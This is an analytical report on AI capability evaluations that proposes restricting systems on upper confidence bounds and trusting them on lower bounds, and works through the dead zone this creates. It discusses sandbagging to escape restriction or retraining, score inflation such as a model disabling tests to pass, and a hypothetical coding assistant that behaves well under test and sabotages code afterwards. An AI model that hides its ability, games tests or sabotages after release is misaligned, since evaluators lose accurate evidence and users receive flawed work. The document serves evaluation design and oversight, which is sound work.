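# Restricting AI systems on upper-bound capability estimates and trusting them on lower-bound estimates: the rule and its dead zone

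## Why one capability test can reward both hiding and inflating ability

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, such as repair a fault in a large program, or find a security flaw and write the code that exploits it. Researchers distinguish this from the system's propensities, which are what it tends to do. Companies and governments base highly consequential decisions about releasing models partly on evaluations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

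Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that developers and regulators use capability test results to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, while organisations that adopt AI use them to judge whether it can take over a task. A high score can therefore lead people to restrict a system or to give it more freedom to act. When the same ability can have both consequences, someone may gain from a score that understates or overstates it, depending on the system's true level of ability.

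### What the test measures

Evaluators see a system's performance on a finite set of tasks, not its capability itself, and they choose the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools or training to bring out everything the system can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) defines it as recovering a model's true capability level, whether the model underperforms for strategic or benign reasons.

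A model's score depends heavily on the test conditions, as the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) illustrate. GPT-5.3-Codex is a coding agent, a system that writes, runs and edits software over many steps. For capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver attacks a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden string, OpenAI gave the model a Linux machine with hacking tools and credited it with a challenge if at least one of twelve attempts succeeded. For CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, OpenAI scored single attempts to measure consistency. An agent that solves a challenge on 20% of independent attempts will solve it at least once in twelve attempts 93% of the time, so both figures accurately describe the agent.

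Here, a system's true capability means the percentage of tasks in a large pool of relevant tasks that it would complete under stated conditions and with full elicitation. Its score, x, is the percentage it completes of the tasks that happen to be in the test.

### Restriction and permission

A restriction is a safeguard or limit placed on a system because it may be dangerously capable. In February 2026, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model's cybersecurity capability was "High" under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. According to *Cyber Safety*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, automated monitors look for suspicious activity and send high-risk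 requests to a less capable model, GPT-5.2. Users doing legitimate security work can regain access by verifying their identity.

Restrictions can hurt a developer much more than that. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out its highest danger level, "Critical", for an upcoming model, Astra, and was pausing internal work on Astra wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the Critical threshold. By then, OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers at first.

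A permission is a task or degree of autonomy that someone grants because a system looks competent. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for keeping evidence on the work of coding agents, defines several levels of permission. At the lowest level, the agent only suggests code, and a human applies every change. At an intermediate level, it edits files without approval at each step, then hands them back. At the highest, it merges code into the project and deploys it unattended, within a policy that humans set. The agent gets each level for a class of tasks when its test results meet that level's requirements. It loses the level if a measure passes its limit in later tests or real use, as might happen after a model upgrade.

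Few organisations have gone that far. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found 54 merges that automation had authorised, 0.07% of the total. A competence test is also best read as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a permission. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that a developer can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) holds that some kinds of action should always need human approval.

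The danger threshold, T_D, is the capability at which restrictions are warranted, and the competence threshold, T_C, is the capability at which a permission is warranted. If, for illustration, T_C is 50 and T_D is 60, the threshold gap, G = T_D − T_C, is 10 points. The gap is positive because the system becomes useful before it becomes dangerous. A system with a true capability of 55 should get the permission and needs no restriction.

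Using one scale for both is a simplification, since a hacking test and a gate for merging code contain different tasks. It is reasonable for coding agents because finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether the goal is to exploit it or fix it, and the evaluations that alarmed OpenAI in August 2026 indicated large advances in both agentic coding and cybersecurity. Using one scale would be much harder to defend for, say, programming and virology.

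### Sampling noise and systematic error

Suppose the system with a true capability of 55 takes a test of 100 questions drawn at random from the pool. It will rarely score exactly 55, and might score 51 or 60 depending on which questions came up and how its attempts went. Statisticians call this variation sampling noise, and a confidence bound expresses how much of it to allow for.

A one-sided 95% upper bound is a figure that evaluators calculate from the score by a method that puts it at or above the true capability in 95 tests out of 100. The lower bound does the same job in the other direction. (The 95% describes the method's record over many tests. It is not the probability that this particular system lies below this particular figure.) For a test of n independent questions, a good approximation to the distance between the score and either bound is

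margin = 1.645 × √( x(100 − x) / n ).

A score of 55 on 100 questions has a margin of 8.2 points, so the lower bound is 46.8 and the upper bound is 63.2. On this evidence, the system could be below the competence threshold or above the danger threshold. Quadrupling the number of questions to 400 halves the margin to 4.1 points, giving bounds of 50.9 and 59.1. Each margin is 1.645 standard errors, rather than the 1.96 used for a two-sided 95% interval, because each bound guards against error in only one direction.

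Asking more questions doesn't reduce systematic error, which pushes every answer the same way. Refusals, for example, lower a model's score. On a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2-Thinking declined or deflected 30% of the questions, which reduced its score. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Weak elicitation also lowers scores. If a poor choice of tools held a system with a true capability of 62 down to 54, ten thousand questions would yield a precise upper bound of about 54.8, which is still about seven points below the system's true capability.

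Other errors push scores up. Data contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions. Bengio and colleagues also describe multiple-choice tests on which models reach correct answers through shortcuts. Fixing one kind of error can worsen another. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, so it built a fresh version from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine. Astra still far outperformed its predecessor on the new version, but a 20-question test has a margin of about 18 points for a system that solves half of it, if each question counts once.

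### What hiding and inflating are worth

Some systematic errors in capability tests arise because someone benefits from them. Sandbagging means performing below one's ability on a test, deliberately or because of training. Researchers have observed it in experiments, and *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) formally models a system that underplays its dangerous abilities to avoid being decommissioned or retrained. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes this from holding back effort on safety-critical work such as security review, which happens on the job and may never appear in a capability score.

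Inflation is the reverse, a score above what the system can do in honest use. It has a long history outside AI. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) mentions smartphones whose software boosts performance during common benchmarks. Its AI example is closer to a merge gate. OpenAI's o3 model "solved" a difficult coding task by disabling the tests that its code had to pass.

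Two-sided gaming means hiding ability where a high result brings restrictions and inflating it where a high result brings permissions. To see when each is worthwhile, suppose that evaluators ignore the bounds and act only on the point estimate, the score x. They restrict any system that scores 60 or more and grant the permission to any system that scores 50 or more. Both can apply at once, since an agent may be allowed to merge code unattended while its security requests go through a filter. Let the permission be worth +1 to whoever controls the score, and the restriction −1.

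| True capability | Payoff if the score matches it | Best payoff from a false score | How to get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | +1 | Inflate to between 50 and 59 |
| 55 | +1 | +1 | No gain from gaming |
| 65 | 0 (permission and restriction) | +1 | Hide ability, scoring between 50 and 59 |

Weak and strong systems end up aiming for the same ten-point range. This holds even if the stakes are unequal, as long as a system gains something from the permission and loses something from the restriction. A system at 65 does have to hide its ability fairly precisely. If it scored 45, it would avoid the restriction but also lose the permission, and if the permission is worth more to it than avoiding the restriction, it would have done better to be honest.

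The problem is worse when the gap is negative, because the same system can gain from a false score in either direction. Suppose the thresholds are swapped, so that danger begins at 50 and competence at 60. A system at 55 that scores honestly gets −1, since it is restricted and has no permission. It can reach 0 either by hiding ability, which removes the restriction, or by inflating it, which adds the permission.

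Near a threshold, a system can change how it is treated by slightly distorting its score. A system at 61 escapes restriction by giving up two points, which is well within the 4-point margin of a 400-question test, so the score alone would not reveal the distortion. The point estimate can also put a system on the wrong side of a threshold when the system isn't cheating. On a 100-question test, a system with a true capability of 62 scores below 60 about 30% of the time, and one at 48 scores 50 or more about 38% of the time.

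### Whose payoff it is

The table doesn't specify who controls the score, but the obvious candidate is the developer, which sells autonomy to customers and loses sales and time when its system is restricted. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The developer's interests match the signs in the table fairly well, but it also has a reputation to protect, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.3-Codex under its own rules even though it called the evidence inconclusive.

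Talking about an AI system's interests need not imply that it has desires or consciousness. Kovařík and colleagues argue that it is enough for the system to behave as if it were reasoning strategically. Its payoffs may differ considerably from the developer's. Sending suspicious requests to an older model annoys the developer's customers, but the newer model has no obvious reason to mind. Retraining or decommissioning might matter to it far more. A system with no interest in autonomy may also inflate its scores simply because its training rewarded passing tests.

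Whom an evaluator can rely on depends on whether the system or the developer is hiding the ability. If the system is hiding an ability that the developer would like to sell, the developer has good reason to help bring it out. If the developer is hiding it, the developer's own elicitation is worth little, and outside evaluators need their own access. Taylor and colleagues list deliberate training to subvert dangerous-capability evaluations among the possible causes of sandbagging. They also list causes that benefit nobody, such as a botched attempt to remove dangerous knowledge, or training against refusals that teaches a model to underperform quietly. Changing the incentives will not prevent these accidents, so a decision rule's margins have to allow for them.

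The two decisions are also vulnerable to opposite errors. A regulator who fears releasing a dangerous system should worry that its true capability is higher than the score, while a customer about to let an agent deploy code unattended should worry that the agent's is lower. The point estimate protects neither of them. Evaluators could instead restrict a system whenever the upper bound reaches T_D, and grant it the permission only when the lower bound reaches T_C.

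## The rule and its four possible outcomes

Written out, the rule is a pair of separate tests:

- restrict the system if U ≥ T_D
- grant the permission if L ≥ T_C

U is the upper bound on the system's capability, and L is the lower bound. Because uncertainty counts against the system in both decisions, it stays unrestricted only if U is low enough to rule out dangerous capability, and it gets the permission only if L is high enough to establish competence.

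Some AI developers already follow something like the restriction half of the rule. OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack given only a high-level goal. When OpenAI could not rule out either ability for Astra, it tightened the model's access to networks and tools and set monitors to read its reasoning and interrupt risky activity. OpenAI had reasoned the same way about biology when it released GPT-5, activating safeguards even though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

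Anthropic's earlier safety policy, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, let a model stay on a lower tier of safeguards if testing showed that it was "sufficiently below" the danger thresholds. A model slightly under a threshold would not obviously qualify, so the policy had a margin, but it was stated in words rather than as a number. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgement.

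*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes an explicit statistical bound for the permission half of the rule. It would score each high-risk deployment on five dimensions (risk, alignment, externality, control and auditability) and require every score to reach its threshold. Where human safety, critical infrastructure or national security is involved, the lower end of each score's confidence interval would also have to reach the threshold. One bound is enough under that scheme because a higher score always helps the applicant. The rule in this report needs two because a high capability score supports both trusting a system and restricting it.

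### Four outcomes

Either test can go either way, so there are four combinations.

A system is permitted and unrestricted when L reaches T_C and U stays below T_D. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar case. OpenAI released the three GPT-5.6 models in July 2026 and judged that none reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement, so they needed no High-level safeguards in that category. The match is loose because releasing a model doesn't show that it passed a lower-bound test of competence at any particular job.

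The same three models are permitted but restricted in cybersecurity and biology, where OpenAI treats them as High and attaches safeguards. This outcome requires L to reach T_C and U to reach T_D. GPT-6 Astra is a more extreme example because it meets the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* calls it the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. OpenAI released it with much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, whether a user or the model itself causes them. A system can be both good enough to use and dangerous enough to need safeguards, so one above both thresholds should be permitted but restricted.

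A system is neither restricted nor trusted when both bounds fall below their thresholds. Take a coding agent that scores 40, with a margin of 4 points each way, when T_C is 50 and T_D is 60. Its bounds are 36 and 44. It would keep suggesting changes for a human to apply, and nobody would need to filter its security requests.

The remaining outcome is restriction without permission, where U reaches T_D but L falls short of T_C. The system might be dangerous and might not be competent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came close to this in early 2026. One of the company's danger thresholds concerned automating AI research, and the model scored near the top of what most of the autonomy tests could measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to conclude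 that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and did not add the next tier. The blogger thezvi, in the post *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought the decision was right but that the system for reaching it had broken down.

If Anthropic had applied the two-bound rule to the test results alone, it would have had to restrict the model, because the scores set no upper bound on its ability. The same scores would not have justified giving the model a junior researcher's job. Tests of this kind can rule out a capability when a model fails them, but passing them shows only that the model can do the tests.

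### Where the cut-offs fall

Each bound is the score plus or minus a margin:

U = x + a and L = x − b.

Both margins allow for sampling noise. Margin a also includes an elicitation allowance, for ability that the test failed to bring out, and margin b includes a reliability discount, for inflated scores and for unreliable performance in real use. Substituting into the rule turns each test into a cut-off on the score:

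- restrict if x ≥ T_D − a
- permit if x ≥ T_C + b

Increasing a lowers the restriction cut-off further below the danger threshold, and increasing b raises the permission cut-off further above the competence threshold. If the competence threshold is below the danger threshold, the cut-offs move towards each other as measurement gets worse and eventually cross.

Before they cross, there is a clear band, a range of scores that earn the permission without triggering the restriction:

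T_C + b ≤ x < T_D − a.

Its width is (T_D − a) − (T_C + b), which is G − (a + b). It exists only if a + b is less than the threshold gap. After the cut-offs cross, the scores between them trigger the restriction without earning the permission. This is the dead zone:

T_D − a ≤ x < T_C + b.

The dead zone's width is (a + b) − G, so it exists only if a + b exceeds the gap G. The clear band's width is the negative of this, so the two can never exist together. If a + b equals G, neither exists, and gaining a fraction of a point can take a system straight from having no permission and no restriction to having both.

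When T_C is 50 and T_D is 60, margins of 4 points on each side leave a narrow clear band. Sampling noise alone requires margins of about that size on a 400-question test. On a 100-question test, it requires about 8 points on each side, which produces a dead zone.

| Outcome | Scores, with margins of 4 | Scores, with margins of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither permitted nor restricted | Below 54 | Below 52 |
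| Permitted and unrestricted (clear band) | 54 to just under 56 | None |
| Restricted without permission (dead zone) | None | 52 to just under 58 |
| Permitted but restricted | 56 and above | 58 and above |

If a system with a true capability of 55 scores exactly 55 on the shorter test, the rule gets both decisions wrong.

Whenever the gap is positive, the rule makes at least one mistake about every system in the dead zone. With perfect measurement, a system below T_C would get neither consequence, one between the thresholds would get only the permission, and one above T_D would get both. No true level of capability calls for a restriction without a permission. A system in the dead zone is therefore wrongly restricted, wrongly refused the permission, or both, and the evaluators can't tell which.

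When the gap is negative, there is a dead zone even without measurement error. If danger begins at 50 and competence at 60, a system at 55 is dangerous and not good enough to trust, so restricting it and withholding the permission is correct. This dead zone is ten points wide, and the margins widen it further. Opus 4.6 falls between the positive and negative cases if the job in question is that of a junior researcher. The danger that worried Anthropic was that the model could do that job, and the permission would let it do the same job. T_C and T_D are then almost equal, so G is about zero and any doubt creates a dead zone.

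The width of the dead zone depends only on the sum of the margins, but its position depends on each of them. Suppose evaluators suspect weak elicitation and raise a to 12 while keeping b at 4. The dead zone is then six points wide and runs from 48 to 54. Some systems that score below the competence threshold would be restricted as potentially dangerous, because a is larger than the gap between the competence and danger thresholds, the range in which a system is useful and safe.

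The either-or result assumes a single scale and a single pair of margins. If danger and competence are tested separately, each system has two scores, and all four outcomes can occur among systems tested in the same way. Margins can also differ between systems, so a thoroughly tested model may have a clear band while a hastily tested one has a dead zone, even though the same thresholds apply to both.

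The dead zone arises because the rule is cautious in both decisions, using the upper bound to restrict a system and the lower bound to trust it. When the gap is positive, using the same bound for both would eliminate the dead zone. If that bound reached T_D, it would also be above T_C, so every restricted system would have the permission as well. But using only the lower bound would leave a system unrestricted until even the low estimate of its capability reached T_D, and using only the upper bound would grant autonomy based on the high estimate.

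### Guard bands in measurement standards

Manufacturers and inspectors have a similar problem when a product must fall between two limits. *Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM 106, republished by OIML in 2012), the main international guide, gives the example of a motor oil whose viscosity must lie between 12.5 and 16.3 mm²/s. A laboratory measures 13.6, which is inside the limits, but the standard uncertainty (the standard deviation of the plausible true values) is 1.8, so the probability that the oil meets the specification is only 66%.

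The simplest policy is to accept anything that measures within the limits, which is the point-estimate rule. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from Britain's accreditation service for laboratories, gives the usual objection that a product measuring exactly at a limit has a 50% chance of being on the wrong side of it. The remedy is a guard band, the distance between the legal limit and a stricter limit for measured values. For example, if a food store may be no warmer than 4 °C, it passes only if the thermometer shows no more than 4 °C minus the measurement uncertainty.

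OIML uses the term "guarded acceptance" for applying a stricter limit inside the permitted interval. The two-bound rule is guarded acceptance at both ends of the interval from T_C to T_D. Margin b is the guard band at the bottom, margin a is the guard band at the top, and the clear band is the guide's acceptance interval. The main difference is that, outside this interval, an inspector rejects oil that is too thin and oil that is too thick in the same way, whereas an AI system loses a permission at one end and incurs a restriction at the other. If the guard bands overlap, both can happen to the same system.

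Two guard bands can take up most of a permitted interval. In the guide's example, the interval is four standard uncertainties wide, and only readings in roughly its central tenth give at least 95% confidence that the product conforms. With a ten-point gap, that means a standard uncertainty of 2.5 points and scores between about 54.5 and 55.5. The clear band in the table is twice as wide because the rule allows a 5% error rate for each decision, whereas the guide's 5% covers both ends together. Separate allowances seem reasonable here, since an undetected danger and an incompetent agent may hurt different people, but they add little room. By the guide's method, the acceptance interval shrinks to a single value when the permitted interval is 3.92 standard uncertainties wide. With separate allowances, the clear band does so at 3.29.

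### Who bears the doubt

Guard bands can also favour the party under inspection. In OIML's speeding example, police use a radar device with a standard uncertainty of 2% on a road with a 100 km/h limit. They want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke the limit before they issue a ticket. That requires a margin of 3.09 standard uncertainties, so the threshold for a ticket is 100 / (1 − 0.02 × 3.09), or about 107 km/h. A driver measured at 105 km/h was probably speeding but gets no ticket. The guide calls this guarded rejection, and says it is common when people want clear evidence that a limit was exceeded before they act.

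The radar approach, applied to the danger threshold, would restrict a system only once its lower bound reached T_D. With margins of 4, restrictions would begin at a score of 64, instead of 56 under the two-bound rule. A developer could fairly say that a restriction is also a negative action and should need clear evidence. The best reply is that a speeding ticket punishes something that has already happened, and missing one driver at 105 does little harm, whereas a restriction is meant to prevent harm that might be very large.

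Still, a threat to public safety doesn't automatically settle who should get the benefit of the doubt. The guide gives another example of guarded rejection from food testing, a screening test for nandrolone, a steroid that is banned as a growth promoter but occurs naturally in some animals. The limit is 2.00 µg/L, but the laboratory treats a sample as suspect only from 2.37 µg/L. The farmer gets the benefit of the doubt even though a suspect result leads only to a second test to confirm it. According to the guide, where to set such limits is a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of error. The case for counting doubt against an AI system is therefore strongest when the danger is severe and the restriction has little downside, and considerably weaker when the restriction keeps a useful system off the market.

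A standard for machined parts sets a general rule for who bears the burden of measurement uncertainty. ISO 14253-1, *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017), defines an "uncertainty zone" around each limit, where a measurement can establish neither that a part conforms nor that it doesn't. By default, either finding requires 95% probability. If errors are normally distributed and the limits are far apart compared with the uncertainty, the zone extends 1.65 standard uncertainties to each side of the limit. Earlier editions used 2. *Understanding the ramifications of important proposed changes to decision rules* (Shakarji and Phillips, 2015) describes the proposal to cut this distance, called the guard band, to 82.5% of its previous size, which gives the same multiplier as a one-sided 95% confidence bound.

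Inside the zone, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023), an identical adoption of the ISO text, counts the uncertainty against whoever is measuring to prove conformity or nonconformity, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. A supplier who wants to show that a part is good must therefore get a measurement well inside the limits, while a customer who wants to send it back must get one well outside them. The burden stays with the same party even if it hires an outside laboratory.

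The standard points out that this can trap a reseller, who is first a customer and then a supplier. If a part measures within the uncertainty zone, the reseller can't prove to the manufacturer that it is bad or to the next buyer that it is good. A developer whose system is in the dead zone is in much the same position, unable to show the regulator that the system is safe or the customer that it is competent. Unlike the reseller's two proofs, however, the developer's concern different limits. The reseller may also be able to escape the trap by relying on the manufacturer's own measurements.

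The two-bound rule agrees with ISO 14253-1 when a developer runs the tests to win freedom for its system, but departs from it when a regulator runs them to impose a restriction. Under the ISO principle, the regulator would have to prove that the system was dangerous, just as traffic police have to prove that a driver was speeding. The two-bound rule counts measurement uncertainty against the system no matter who runs the tests. Anyone who adopts the rule should say this in advance, because developers used to ordinary product standards might expect the opposite.

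Measurement standards also allow inspectors to postpone a decision. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Guidelines for Decision Rules* (2002) provides for a "transition zone" of results that lead to neither acceptance nor rejection. In one example from UKAS, a pressure of up to 120 kPa passes, one above 130 kPa fails, and anything in between means a retest, provided that the measurement is precise enough. As it stands, the two-bound rule has no such category, so a doubtful result has immediate consequences. In the dead zone, the system is restricted and is also not trusted.

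The analogy with machined parts is weakest on systematic error. OIML assumes that the measurer has already corrected for all recognised significant systematic effects, so the guard band only has to cover the remaining uncertainty. Evaluators of AI systems often know that refusals or poor elicitation might be lowering a score, but not by how much, so they have to include a guess in the margin. Unlike the viscosity of motor oil, an AI system's score may also change with the consequences attached to it, and the two-bound rule alters those consequences.

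## What the rule does to the incentive to game the test

The two-bound rule seems to remove the incentive for two-sided gaming, because uncertainty counts against the system in both decisions. Whether it does depends on how far a system can move the two bounds through its behavior in the test.

Suppose a system always gets its lowest possible upper bound (U) and highest possible lower bound (L) by making a full, honest effort. Cheating could then only raise U, which might trigger a restriction, or lower L, which might lose the system a permission. A system that dislikes restrictions and values permissions would have no reason to cheat. But the rule removes the incentive fully only if the system can't lower U or raise L by cheating.

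That condition fails whenever U is the score plus a fixed margin, because a system that deliberately loses a point also lowers U by a point. Similarly, a system can raise L by inflating its score, although gaining points it can't honestly earn is usually harder than losing points on purpose.

Evaluators could settle for a weaker guarantee, that the upper bound U never falls below the true capability, whatever the system does. No dangerous system would then escape restriction. A system with a true capability of 55 might still have a reason to lower its upper bound from 63 to 58, but this would do no harm, since the system is below the danger threshold of 60.

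### Erratic hiding and steady hiding

The rule does work against a system that hides its capability clumsily. Suppose a system with a true capability of 65 answers four batches of questions, scoring 65 on two with full effort and 45 on two where it holds back. Its average is 55, but the scores vary so much that the 95% margin is 13.6 points. (This margin uses 2.35 standard errors instead of 1.645 because four results give only a rough estimate of the spread.) The upper bound U is 68.6 and the lower bound L is 41.4, so the system faces the restriction and doesn't get the permission. Full effort would at least have earned it the permission.

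For a given average, scatter never helps, because it raises U and lowers L. But evaluators have to look for it, because the formula given earlier for independent questions uses only the overall score and the number of questions. On a test of about 750 questions, that formula would give the erratic system a margin of 3 points, the same as if the system had performed evenly.

A more disciplined system spreads its failures across the four batches. If it scores 52, 54, 56 and 58, its average is still 55, but the margin is only 3 points, so U is 58 and L is 52. The system is unrestricted and has the permission, although its true capability is five points above the danger threshold. The evaluators applied the rule correctly, and their bounds fairly describe the performance they saw, but their margins allowed for bad luck in the choice of questions and not for deliberate failures.

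With margins of 3, the clear band runs from 53 to just under 57. Under the point-estimate rule, the target ran from 50 to just under 60, so using two bounds has cut it from ten points to four. This makes gaming somewhat harder, because a system at 61 now has to lower its score by just over four points instead of just over one.

Hitting the smaller target is still quite feasible. A system that fails questions at random, at a rate that gives it an average of 55, would land in the clear band about 73% of the time. If the permission and the restriction matter equally to the system, it loses nothing by missing, because a score above the band brings both, a score below brings neither, and either result is as good for it as answering honestly.

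### Closing the clear band

Evaluators who suspect a system is hiding capability can add an elicitation allowance to the upper margin. Suppose they add 10 points, so that a is 13 and b is still 3. The restriction now starts at a score of 47 and the permission at 53. The system at 65 can escape the restriction only by scoring below 47, but then it loses the permission, so even its best false score leaves it no better off than an honest one.

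The table gives the payoffs when the permission is worth +1 and the restriction −1, and an honest score equals the true capability.

| True capability | Margins of 3: honest score | Margins of 3: best false score | With allowance: honest score | With allowance: best false score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 55 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

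The allowance works because it eliminates the clear band, the range of scores that brought the permission without the restriction. Both weak and strong systems were aiming for that band, and a system that controls its score will aim for such a range as long as one exists. The band was four points wide, so the first four points of the allowance closed it and the other six created a dead zone from 47 to just under 53.

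An allowance of exactly four points would have closed the band without opening a dead zone. But evaluators can't set the allowance to match the gap between the thresholds, because it has to reflect how much ability the test might have missed. So on a single scale where the system controls its score, an allowance that removes the gamer's target will, in practice, also create a dead zone.

This makes honest systems that score between 47 and 53 worse off. They already lacked the permission when the margins were 3, and now they are restricted too. Honest systems that score between 53 and 57 keep the permission but are now restricted. If their scores are accurate, none of these systems is dangerous.

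The dead zone also gives some systems a small new incentive to underperform. A system that would honestly score 48 can escape its restriction by deliberately scoring just over a point lower. This deception is harmless because the system is well below the danger threshold, but it means that some systems still benefit from dishonesty even under the stricter rule.

### Gaming that survives

The zeros in the table depend on the restriction and the permission having equal stakes. If the restriction lowers a system's payoff by 2 and the permission raises it by only 1, an honest score of 65 yields −1 and a score of 46 yields 0, so the system still has an incentive to hide its capability. If the permission adds 2 and the restriction subtracts 1, the system at 65 has no incentive to distort its score, but the one at 45 gains by inflating its score to 53.

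Once the clear band is gone, systems with the same priorities all have an incentive to push their scores in the same direction. This should make gaming easier to police, if evaluators know what the party controlling the score cares about. A developer whose release is at stake, as OpenAI's was with Astra, may well care more about avoiding a restriction than about gaining any one permission. In that case, the main worry would be that it hides capability.

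A system might also behave as though it would rather avoid the extra work that comes with a permission. It can then fail the competence test on purpose, which lowers its score and, with it, its lower bound. The rule doesn't correct this, because it relies on permission being a reward. This mostly harms customers, who go without a capable agent.

Using separate tests for danger and competence makes gaming easier. A system could score 40 on a hacking test and 65 on a coding test, and so avoid the restriction and earn the permission. Closing the clear band no longer helps, because no single score has to be low enough for one decision and high enough for the other. The danger test's upper bound must therefore hold on its own, even when a system hides its ability. Models can underperform selectively in this way. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted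 Sandbagging* (2026) cites experiments by van der Weij and colleagues in which frontier models underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping up their general performance. A big difference between two scores that normally rise together would at least be suspicious.

### Countervailing incentives

Economists call the temptation to lie in either direction "countervailing incentives". Lewis and Sappington (1989) analysed a regulated firm that knows its own costs better than the regulator does in *Countervailing incentives in agency problems*. In the model, firms with a higher marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) have lower fixed costs, so a firm that exaggerates one cost must understate the other. Aguirre and Beitia (2014) restate the result in *Countervailing Incentives in Adverse Selection Models*: firms with low marginal costs are tempted to overstate them, and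 firms with high marginal costs are tempted to understate them.

The regulator's best contract gives identical terms to a range of firms in the middle. One firm within that range makes zero profit, and profits rise towards both ends. In *Inflexible Rules in Incentive Problems* (1989), Lewis and Sappington use countervailing incentives to explain why contracts tend to have standard terms that vary only in exceptional circumstances.

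A clear band gives the best treatment to scores in the middle, so weak and strong systems both try to look average. A dead zone removes that incentive by treating those scores worst, just as Lewis and Sappington's regulator removes the incentive to lie by making the middle unattractive.

Economic theory supports the idea that somebody in the middle has to do badly, but it doesn't imply that a dead zone is the best policy or that they should do as badly as they can under the two-bound rule. The regulator in that theory can pay firms, has to let every firm at least break even, and chooses terms using the probability of each level of cost. The two-bound rule makes two yes-or-no decisions without payments or probabilities of that kind, and it can leave an honest system worse off than if nobody had tested it.

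### Tests that can be falsified

Lewis and Sappington's firm makes a claim about itself, but a system in a capability test has to produce a performance, and faking one may take a lot of effort. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) ask how to design a test when an agent can secretly make its true state look like a different one, but loses more by doing so the bigger the lie. The agent always wants approval, and the tester wants to approve only agents that meet a baseline standard.

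Under certain assumptions about how hard it is to lie, the best test provably applies a stricter standard than the baseline. Agents who meet the baseline but not the stricter standard then fake their way up to it. If faking is hard enough, the tester approves every compliant agent and rejects every other agent. If faking is easier, the tester also has to approve some noncompliant agents with a certain probability, so that they have less to gain from faking. If it is easier still, some compliant agents also fail to get approval. When faking takes no effort, the test conveys no information, and the tester has to rely on prior beliefs.

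This gives margin b a purpose beyond allowing for sampling noise. Suppose the competence threshold is 50, the permission adds 1 to a system's payoff, and each point of inflation subtracts 0.1. A pass mark of 60 would deter a system at 49, which would lose 1.1 by inflating its score enough to pass, more than the permission is worth. A system at 55 would lose only 0.5, so it would inflate its score and pass. Awkwardly, the design relies on competent systems cheating a little, because the system at 55 fails if it refuses to inflate its score.

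The result about free falsification is more relevant to the danger threshold. A capable system can hide its ability by giving wrong answers, which takes almost no effort. Faking an ability it lacks is harder, so a high score is still evidence of ability, while a low score may be very weak evidence of inability. As Kovařík and colleagues point out, testing a strategic system that recognises tests can put a lower bound on its capability but not an upper one.

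Perez-Richet and Skreta's agent is tempted to move its test result in only one direction, so their theorem doesn't cover a system aiming for a clear band. The theorem fits better once the band has closed and the system is tempted either only to raise its result or only to lower it. Perez-Richet and Skreta also show that, when falsification is free, a test can be useful only if it comes with some way of detecting falsification.

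### What strategic behaviour does to 1,000 tests

Kovařík and colleagues illustrate how much less useful a test can be when its subject behaves strategically. In their example, a company has built a coding assistant and thinks there is a 50% chance that it is misaligned, meaning it would prefer to write code with security flaws. The company runs 1,000 tests, releases the assistant only if it finds no deliberate flaw, and then uses it 10,000 times.

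If a misaligned assistant sabotaged 1% of tasks at random, it would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing all 1,000 test tasks, so a clean record would be very reassuring. But a misaligned assistant that can recognise a test will behave well throughout and sabotage code later, so the company's estimate should stay at 50%, as if it had run no tests.

If the assistant can't distinguish tests from real use, it has to pick one rate of sabotage for both. If it gains from each act of sabotage and doesn't care whether it is shelved or released to do honest work, its best rate is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, it has a 37% chance of passing and will then introduce about ten flaws on average. A clean record should lower the company's estimate from 50% to about 27%, so it is useful evidence but far from proof.

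Running more tests may not help if the assistant can't always recognise a test but expects to see unmistakable signs of real use at some point after release. It may then do best to behave perfectly until it sees such a sign, however many tests are run.

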